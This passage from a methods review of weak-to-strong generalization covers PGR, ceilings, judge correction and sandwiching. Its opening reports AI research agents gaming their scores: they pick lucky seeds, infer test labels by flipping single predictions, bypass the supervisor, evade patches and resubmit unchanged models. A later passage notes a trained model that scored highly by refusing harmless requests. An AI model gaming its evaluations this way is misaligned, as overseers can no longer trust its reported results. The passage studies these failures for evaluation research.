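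Agents also **selected lucky random seeds**. In the extreme case, an agent trained many students that differed only in their seed, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Human researchers can choose seeds this way too, but here the luck could also affect the next round of training labels.

Agents **inferred test labels from the returned scores**. When there are only two possible answers, changing only one prediction reveals the correct answer, because PGR rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. On a 1,000-item test with a floor of 60 per cent and a ceiling of 80 per cent, the gap is 200 items, so each corrected prediction adds 0.005 to PGR. The agents would have guessed about half of the five items correctly anyway, so the gain would be only about 0.01.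 But an agent that did this for every item would score 100 per cent and have a PGR of 2 without learning anything about the task.

Finally, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. They wrote tests for the programming solutions and used the test results as their answers. This is a good way to check a program, but it bypasses both the supervisor and the student, so the PGR doesn't measure how well weak supervision works.

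Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the company detected and disqualified entries of this kind. The researchers also patched the environment, but the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same behaviour returned.

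### How the test set became a validation set

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods, not to measure the chosen one. The agents learned from every returned PGR which ideas to keep, even when they followed all the rules. Disqualifying cheats can't remove this effect, and the 0.97 is the highest of many scores on the same test.

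Luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If 1,000 methods all had the same true PGR and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.16 too high. The agents could build each attempt on the last, so the bias in their best score could be larger than this. The results are given as PGRs without the underlying accuracies, so the standard error of the 0.97 is hard to estimate.

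Wen and colleagues found that methods using shortcuts in mathematics and programming also did well on their out-of-distribution tests, although a method that exploits quirks of one dataset should fail on another. The likely reason is that the new problems differed in source or difficulty but allowed the same shortcuts. If the most common answer is usually correct for both ordinary and competition problems, testing on the competition problems will not expose an agent that relies on it. Scores on the out-of-distribution set also went into the PGR that the agents received, so the agents were optimising for that set as well.

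### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers kept the mathematics and programming tasks out of the main search because agents could solve them without using the supervisor. They then applied two methods from the chat task to these tasks. They could tune the settings but not add or remove parts of a method.

Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The programming score was still about double the human baseline. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. That method depends on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

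These results are better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents developed the methods without feedback from either task. But they cover only two methods and the same pair of models. If the researchers used test scores to tune the settings, the PGRs are somewhat too high.

The third check applied one of the agents' methods to a preference task for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The production trial therefore didn't test the method that scored 0.97.

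Wen and colleagues think the problem was the method's signal for correcting weak labels. They had the base model choose between responses A and B with a single token, and its preference was usually too weak to show which labels were wrong. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. It might work better to let the model reason before choosing, or to compare the probabilities it assigns to whole responses, but they tried neither, so their explanation is plausible but untested. It also fits their broader observation that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

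### Perfect performance as the ceiling

Anthropic's next study, from August 2026, no longer used a weak supervisor or a trained ceiling. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents could not train a model on text from a stronger one, and most of their methods used the small model's own output.

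For each benchmark, the study calculates the share of the gap to perfect performance that training closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{untrained score}}{1 - \text{untrained score}}$$

This has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model as the floor and a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling. The agents optimised the geometric mean of the shares on three to five benchmarks, which rewards improvement on all of them. Shares of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.45 but a geometric mean of 0.26. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the whole score is zero. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the behaviour.

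A perfect-score ceiling avoids several problems that affect PGR. There is no ceiling model that could be badly trained, and the ceiling has no noise. The gap can't be negative, and it was always more than 10 points because Chen and colleagues accepted only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9. The share can't exceed 1.

But setting the ceiling at 1 assumes that a perfect score is both correct and attainable. The researchers inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark to check the labels. Even if 25 random examples contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Random label errors cancel out of PGR when they affect all three scores equally, but they don't cancel here because the ceiling is fixed at 1. For example, if a tenth of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong and a model's true accuracy improves from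 50 to 75 per cent, its measured accuracy improves only from 50 to 70 per cent. The measured PGR is then 0.40, while the true value is 0.50.

Some benchmarks also rely on a judge, so the judge's mistakes can affect the score. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version says only that the benchmarks and evaluations were specified in advance, which is more accurate.

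A model may be unable to reach a score of 1 even with perfect labels. The best sycophancy method closed 26.4 per cent of the gap in a two-billion-parameter model. Without a better estimate of what that model can do, nobody can tell whether 26.4 per cent is most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

An experiment on a much larger model shows that a perfect score can be far above an attainable one. Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent of that gap. If the released model were the ceiling, recovery would be about 90 per cent. That comparison probably overstates how well the agent did, because the agent tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit that produced the final score.

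### Better safeguards, same pressure

Chen and colleagues made direct gaming harder than in the April study. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not discover labels by changing one answer at a time. Another model inspected their code before training. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden for each behaviour and used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Because this made the hidden benchmark a validation set, they used a separate test called Petri for the main experiments. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation, and a judge scores the result.

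The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the selected methods also did better in almost all the Petri tests. These results are much stronger evidence of a real improvement than the optimised scores alone. Monitoring still flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

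Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selection inflates the optimised scores even without cheating, because each winner is the best of roughly 150 methods. They checked how well the optimised score predicted Petri results for two of the behaviours. In the table, a lower Petri score means safer behaviour.

| Method's position by optimised score | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
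|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing. For both behaviours, a higher optimised score didn't reliably mean a safer model. Nearly all the benefit came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking, with little or none from moving higher. For deception, the lowest-ranked method had a positive optimised score but made the model worse than no training. With only four methods tested for each behaviour, the researchers can't tell whether progress stops at the middle or slows down.

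Optimising a single benchmark worked much less well. In one experiment on prompt injection, agents closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark they were optimising. The same method widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0 per cent of it on a third. Experiments on harmful requests also showed almost no transfer. The April agents faced a similar risk, since they optimised a single PGR on a single task.

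A perfect score on a safety benchmark may also be undesirable if a model can reach it by refusing everything. When agents optimised ten safety measures together on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest score was 48.02, but the researchers rejected that version because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all their checks scored 21.61. The main experiments had looser checks on general ability. All ten winning models got worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the test was too small for these drops to be statistically significant.

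### From tasks with answers to tasks without them

Anthropic hopes that success on tasks with a measurable outcome will help with tasks that have none. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use them to train models to evaluate "fuzzier" work, such as deciding how to scope a research project. Those models could then supervise research that people can't easily grade. This plan depends on the methods continuing to work on tasks where nobody can measure PGR.

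The April results give some support to this hope, since one method worked on two new tasks. But the second method made the student worse at judging code, which the researchers could see because they had gold labels. Without those labels, someone could have adopted the method and never noticed the harm.

A more convincing test would treat a gradable task as if it were ungradable. Researchers would fix the method and all its settings, train the student without receiving any scores, and reveal the gold labels only once, at the end. They would need to repeat this on many tasks and predict in advance where the method would fail. Wen and colleagues proposed a possible predictor, the strength of the strong model's untrained predictions, but only after seeing the results.

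The supervisor's mistakes should also resemble those of people judging difficult work. A small Qwen model may make errors that a student can easily average away or correct, while human reviewers may all miss the same problems. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They consider generalisation from easier tasks one of the leading approaches, but expect new difficulties with it when agents do alignment research.

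Some fuzzy judgments eventually become testable. A model trained to scope research projects could predict which ones will succeed, and researchers could compare those predictions with the results a year later. This would be slow and would test only projects that someone carried out, but it would provide evidence about the kind of judgment Anthropic wants to improve.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an AI's output and evaluating the process that produced it. A good record on gradable tasks is evidence about the process, so it helps us evaluate ungradable work only if the process stays much the same without scores. The April agents relied on frequent scores to choose their next experiment. On a task without ground truth, those scores would have to come from an evaluator that the agents could also learn to exploit.

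## Ways to estimate recovery without a trusted ceiling

### Reporting a range

Researchers who cannot train a trustworthy ceiling model may still know roughly where the ceiling lies. Suppose the supervisor scores 40, the student scores 52 and the ceiling is somewhere between 55 and 70. PGR is then between

$$\frac{52-40}{70-40} = 0.40 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{52-40}{55-40} = 0.80$$

This method needs no measurements beyond the two scores, and it assumes only that the true ceiling lies within the limits. An accuracy test always has an upper limit, because no model can score above 100. In this example, PGR must be at least 12/60, or 0.20. If people disagree about the answers, their agreement rate can give a tighter limit.

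The lower limit is harder to justify and matters more. As it approaches the floor, the highest possible PGR grows without bound.

| Lowest plausible ceiling | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|
| 55 | 0.80 |
| 52 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 2.40 |
| 41 | 12.00 |
| 40 | no limit |

Recovery cannot exceed 1 if the ceiling is the best score the strong model can reach. The student is a strong model and scored 52, so the ceiling is at least 52. A higher score from the same strong model under any other training method or prompt would raise this lower bound. The argument fails if the ceiling is the score of one particular model trained on a particular set of gold labels, since a student can beat that score. It also fails if the evaluator overrates the student.

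A range for the ceiling does not account for noise in the floor and the student's score. If those scores could each be off by a point, the range for recovery widens to between 0.34 and 0.88. A more careful method is to calculate a Fieller interval at each end of the ceiling's range and report the lowest and highest values across the two intervals.

Even a wide range allows a precise comparison between two students of the same supervisor. If a second student scores 49, its PGR is three quarters of the first student's whatever the ceiling is, because their gains of 9 and 12 points are divided by the same gap.

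### Comparisons that need no ceiling

Raw gain is enough to show whether the student is better than its supervisor, and the transfer measures in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* extend it to new datasets.

A developer with a few gold labels faces a more practical choice. She could use them to train a weak supervisor, which then labels a large dataset for the strong model, or she could train the strong model on them directly. Dong and colleagues compare the two options with the outperforming ratio:

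$$\text{outperforming ratio} = \frac{\text{error of strong model trained on the few gold labels}}{\text{error of student}}$$

If the strong model has an error rate of 24 per cent after training on the gold labels and the student has an error rate of 20 per cent, the ratio is 1.2, so weak supervision was worth using. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is more accurate and uses fewer resources. The comparison requires one extra training run on a small dataset.

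PGR can look respectable when the outperforming ratio is below 1. In the linear setting that Dong and colleagues analyse, the student copies the supervisor's errors on features the two models share and averages away most of the rest. If the models' features are good enough for the task, the student's expected error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n - d_w - 1}\left(d_{\text{shared}} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_{\text{shared}})\right)$$

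where $n$ is the number of gold labels, $N$ the number of weak labels, $d_w$ and $d_s$ the number of feature dimensions that the supervisor and student use, and $d_{\text{shared}}$ the overlap. The paper's simulations use 200 dimensions for the supervisor and 100 for the student. The table applies its formulas to a hypothetical case with 401 gold labels and 10,000 weak ones, giving errors as multiples of the noise in the gold labels.

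| Shared dimensions | Supervisor | Student | Strong model, 401 gold labels | Ceiling model | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the student recovers more than half of the gap, but the developer would have gotten a better result without the supervisor. The simulations show the same pattern at an overlap of 90, where the student beat its supervisor but not the strong model trained directly.

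The chess results in *Trust Functions* include a similar case. The 4-billion-parameter student has a reported recovery of 74 per cent, but its outperforming ratio is only 0.98 compared with the same model trained on as many gold labels as the teacher used.

The outperforming ratio still needs a trusted test set. Dong and colleagues calculated it on labelled test sets, including 3,708 photographs for their age-estimation task. The ratio is also more sensitive than PGR to random errors in those labels. If a random tenth of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong, error rates of 24 and 20 per cent become 29.2 and 26 per cent, and the ratio falls from 1.20 to 1.12, while PGR would not change.

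A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a better student. On the age-estimation task, adding gold labels reduced the student's error, but the ratio also fell because direct training improved faster. Adding noise to the training labels raised the ratio.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

On open-ended tasks, even the floor and the student's score may depend on a biased judge. Prediction-powered inference corrects such scores by using experts to measure the judge's bias on a small sample. A researcher could use it to estimate how many of a student's responses experts would accept.

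1. The judge grades 10,000 responses and accepts 70 per cent.
2. Experts grade a random sample of 400 other responses by the same student and accept 63 per cent. The judge grades these 400 too and accepts 72 per cent.
3. On the shared sample, the judge is therefore 9 points too generous.
4. The researcher subtracts 9 points from the judge's 70 per cent, which gives 61 per cent.

If $s$ is the expert's verdict on a response and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's, each 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the estimate is

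$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where $N$ is the size of the large sample and $n$ the size of the small one. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

The first term is tiny when the judge grades thousands of responses. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose that in the sample of 400, the judge accepted 52 responses that the experts rejected and rejected 16 that the experts accepted. The standard error is then 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 with the expert labels alone.

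One refinement is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' own 63 per cent. In this example the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.65, which gives 61.7 per cent with a standard error of 1.9 points. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would require a sample of about 650.

To correct PGR, the researcher has to correct the judge's scores against expert grades separately for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, because the judge may favour one of them. Suppose the judge's scores are 50, 70 and 75, for a PGR of 0.80, and the corrections are −3, −9 and −2. The corrected scores are 47, 61 and 73, and PGR falls to 0.54. If each corrected score has a standard error of 2.1 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of PGR is about 0.10. This takes 1,200 expert grades. It makes the ceiling model's score trustworthy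 but doesn't improve the model itself, so the researcher still needs a range if the model was poorly trained.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the researcher samples at random and has no other information about the judge's errors, no unbiased method can make $n$ expert labels worth more than

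$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

even with unlimited judge scores. They then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels.

If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and a judge is right 90 per cent of the time, the judge makes mistakes as often as the model does, so measuring its mistakes is about as hard as measuring the model's. If all of the judge's mistakes are rejections of good answers, 400 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 720 expert labels alone. If the mistakes split evenly between good and bad answers, the judge has no bias, but the 400 labels are worth only about 500. The researcher still needs the expert labels to find out that the bias is zero.

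Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on two benchmarks, using models from 2024. On MMLU, with each judge's own answers replacing the answer key, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. It then slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but not for a stronger model.

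These judges are old, but better ones don't remove the limit, because it depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it grades. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of four. A judge is most likely to be that accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In weak-to-strong experiments, a judge will probably reduce the labels needed most for the supervisor and least for the student and ceiling model, which are harder to grade.

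A high agreement rate does not remove the need for the correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85 per cent agreement can overrate one model by up to 15 points and underrate another by up to 15. These errors could reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart, more than the 26-point gap in the example above.

The best number of judge scores also depends on their price relative to expert labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), trusted labels cost about 16 times as much as judge scores. At that ratio, the judge scores in the example above would cost more than the expert labels, and the total budget could instead buy about 1,050 expert labels, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Buying about 2,000 judge scores would be better, since they give nearly the same precision as 10,000. Human experts can cost far more than 16 times as much as a judge, in which case the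 larger judge sample is worth buying.

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate the rates at which a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. This helps if the rates hold for the responses being judged, but borrowed rates can fail badly, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows. It used judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in part of an image benchmark. Correcting the estimate with error rates from four other image sets gave results from 42 to 87 per cent, depending on the set. Correcting it with rates measured against human labels gave 48 per cent.

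Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't help much. In a ranking experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51 when the method ignored the judge's bias. Removing a specific bias, such as a preference for long responses, requires knowing how far people share it, because the adjustment makes the scores worse if people do prefer the longer responses.

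*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) goes further by replacing gold labels with several imperfect measurements of each item. It infers how accurate each measurement is from their pattern of agreement. For example, if three equally good judges make independent mistakes on yes-or-no items and each pair agrees 68 per cent of the time, each judge must be right either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, and a researcher can usually rule out 20.

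The paper names the assumption that judges err independently as the method's main limitation, although its model relaxes this by allowing for features such as an item's difficulty. The assumption is doubtful for language-model judges, which may share training data and stylistic preferences. Three judges that all get the same 20 per cent of items wrong could also agree 68 per cent of the time while being right on only 58 per cent, and their verdicts alone would not distinguish this case from one with independent errors.

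### Tasks with withheld answers

Researchers can avoid having to estimate the truth by choosing tasks where they know the answer and the supervisor doesn't. They might plant errors in a document, use unpublished laboratory measurements, or ask for forecasts of events that will soon be settled. The weak-to-strong experiment does this by withholding the gold labels from the student's training.

In sandwiching, the weak supervisors are people. Researchers pick a task on which the strong model knows more than non-experts do, but on which experts can still check the answers. Non-experts supervise the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. Suppose non-experts answer 55 per cent of a set of legal questions correctly, a model trained on their labels answers 67 per cent, and the same model trained on experts' labels answers 79 per cent. The usual PGR, which takes the expert-trained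 model as the ceiling, is (67 − 55)/(79 − 55) = 0.50. If the ceiling is instead the experts' own score of, say, 90 per cent, the ratio is (67 − 55)/(90 − 55) = 0.34, and it compares the model trained on non-experts' labels with the experts themselves.

The main advantage over using a small supervising model is that the labels contain real human mistakes. The main drawback is the time it takes the experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions graded by experts, points out that another panel would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the experts write answers or detailed marking rules that others can reuse.

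A method that often leaves the student worse than its supervisor on tasks with known answers is a poor choice for a task without them. A consistent ranking of methods across many varied tasks gives some reason to prefer the top method. The value of PGR is much less likely to transfer than these findings. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, it was about five times as high on language benchmarks as on preference data.

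The spread between tasks gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Suppose a method has an average PGR of 0.50 on ten tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95 per cent interval for its average over similar tasks is 0.32 to 0.68. But the interval for a single new task is

$$0.50 \pm 2.26 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{10}}$$

or about −0.09 to 1.09. Even this assumes that PGR varies normally between tasks and that the new task resembles a random draw from the same collection. A task that nobody can grade differs from all ten in exactly the respect that matters. In sandwiching, experts can see the non-experts' mistakes. On a task beyond human ability, the supervisors' mistakes would include some that experts share, and no experiment graded by experts can measure how a student responds to those.

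### Predicting success from model representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict a student's performance on a task without using any labels for it. They compare the supervisor's and student's representations, the lists of numbers by which each model encodes an input. They argue that the supervisor's mistakes harm the student most when they involve patterns that the student can represent but the supervisor can't.

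To calculate the metric, a researcher runs both models on the same $n$ unlabelled inputs. For each model, she keeps the parts of the representation that vary most between inputs and builds a table $K$ of how similar every pair of inputs is. She then computes

$$P = \frac{K}{n}\left(\frac{K}{n} + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ reflects how strongly training discourages complicated solutions. Multiplying a pattern of labels by $P$ keeps the parts that the model can easily express and shrinks the others towards zero. With $P_w$ for the weak model and $P_s$ for the strong one, the metric is

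$$\left\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w) \right\rVert$$

This metric is the largest share of any single pattern that the strong model can express but the weak model misses. A low value predicts that the student will perform well.

Xue and colleagues tested the metric in three settings. In each, they kept the strong model fixed, varied the weak model and compared the metric with the student's test error.

| Task | Strong model | Weak models | Training |
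|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | final layer only |
| Language tasks | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | final layer only |
| Language tasks | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | whole model |

They report a strong correlation in all three settings. In the molecular experiments, the metric also distinguished between supervisors more finely than model size did. The third setting is the most demanding because the theory assumes fixed representations, and training the whole model changes them, so the researchers used the pretrained model's activations as an approximation.

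A developer could use the metric to choose among candidate supervisors before collecting any labels, but she can't calculate the PGR from it. A correlation stays the same if every student's error rises by 20 points, so it doesn't show how good any student is. The metric also doesn't measure the floor or the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling model has a 20 per cent error rate. One supervisor has an error rate of 40 per cent and its student 25, for a PGR of 0.75. A better supervisor has an error rate of 30 per cent and its student 24, for a PGR of 0.60. If the metric correctly predicted which student would have the lower error, the developer would choose the second supervisor, although the first has the higher PGR.

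A deeper problem for tasks without ground truth is that the metric depends only on the inputs and the models. According to the theory, the gap between the student's and ceiling model's predictions also depends on the true labels, which the metric replaces with a worst case. If experts and crowdworkers would choose different winners from the same response pairs, the metric gives the same number for both sets of preferences, even if the student could learn one set well and the other badly. The metric also has adjustable settings, including $\beta$, and someone with no labels can't check whether she chose them well.

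### What to report

A reader can recalculate PGR with a different floor or ceiling, or judge how far to trust it, if a paper gives the following:

- the raw scores of the supervisor, the untrained student, the trained student and the ceiling model on every task
- the number of test items, and whether all the models answered the same ones
- the number of training runs for each model, the variation between them, and how the researchers chose any run or checkpoint they singled out
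- the evaluator, with the version and prompt of any judge, the opponent for any win rate, and the results of any expert check for each model separately
- the floor, and how many gold labels went into training the supervisor
- the ceiling model's training method, data and tuning, or the reasons for the limits if the paper gives a range
- an interval for PGR, the method used to calculate it, and the sources of noise it includes
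- every case that the researchers omitted or capped, with the rule they applied and the raw gain
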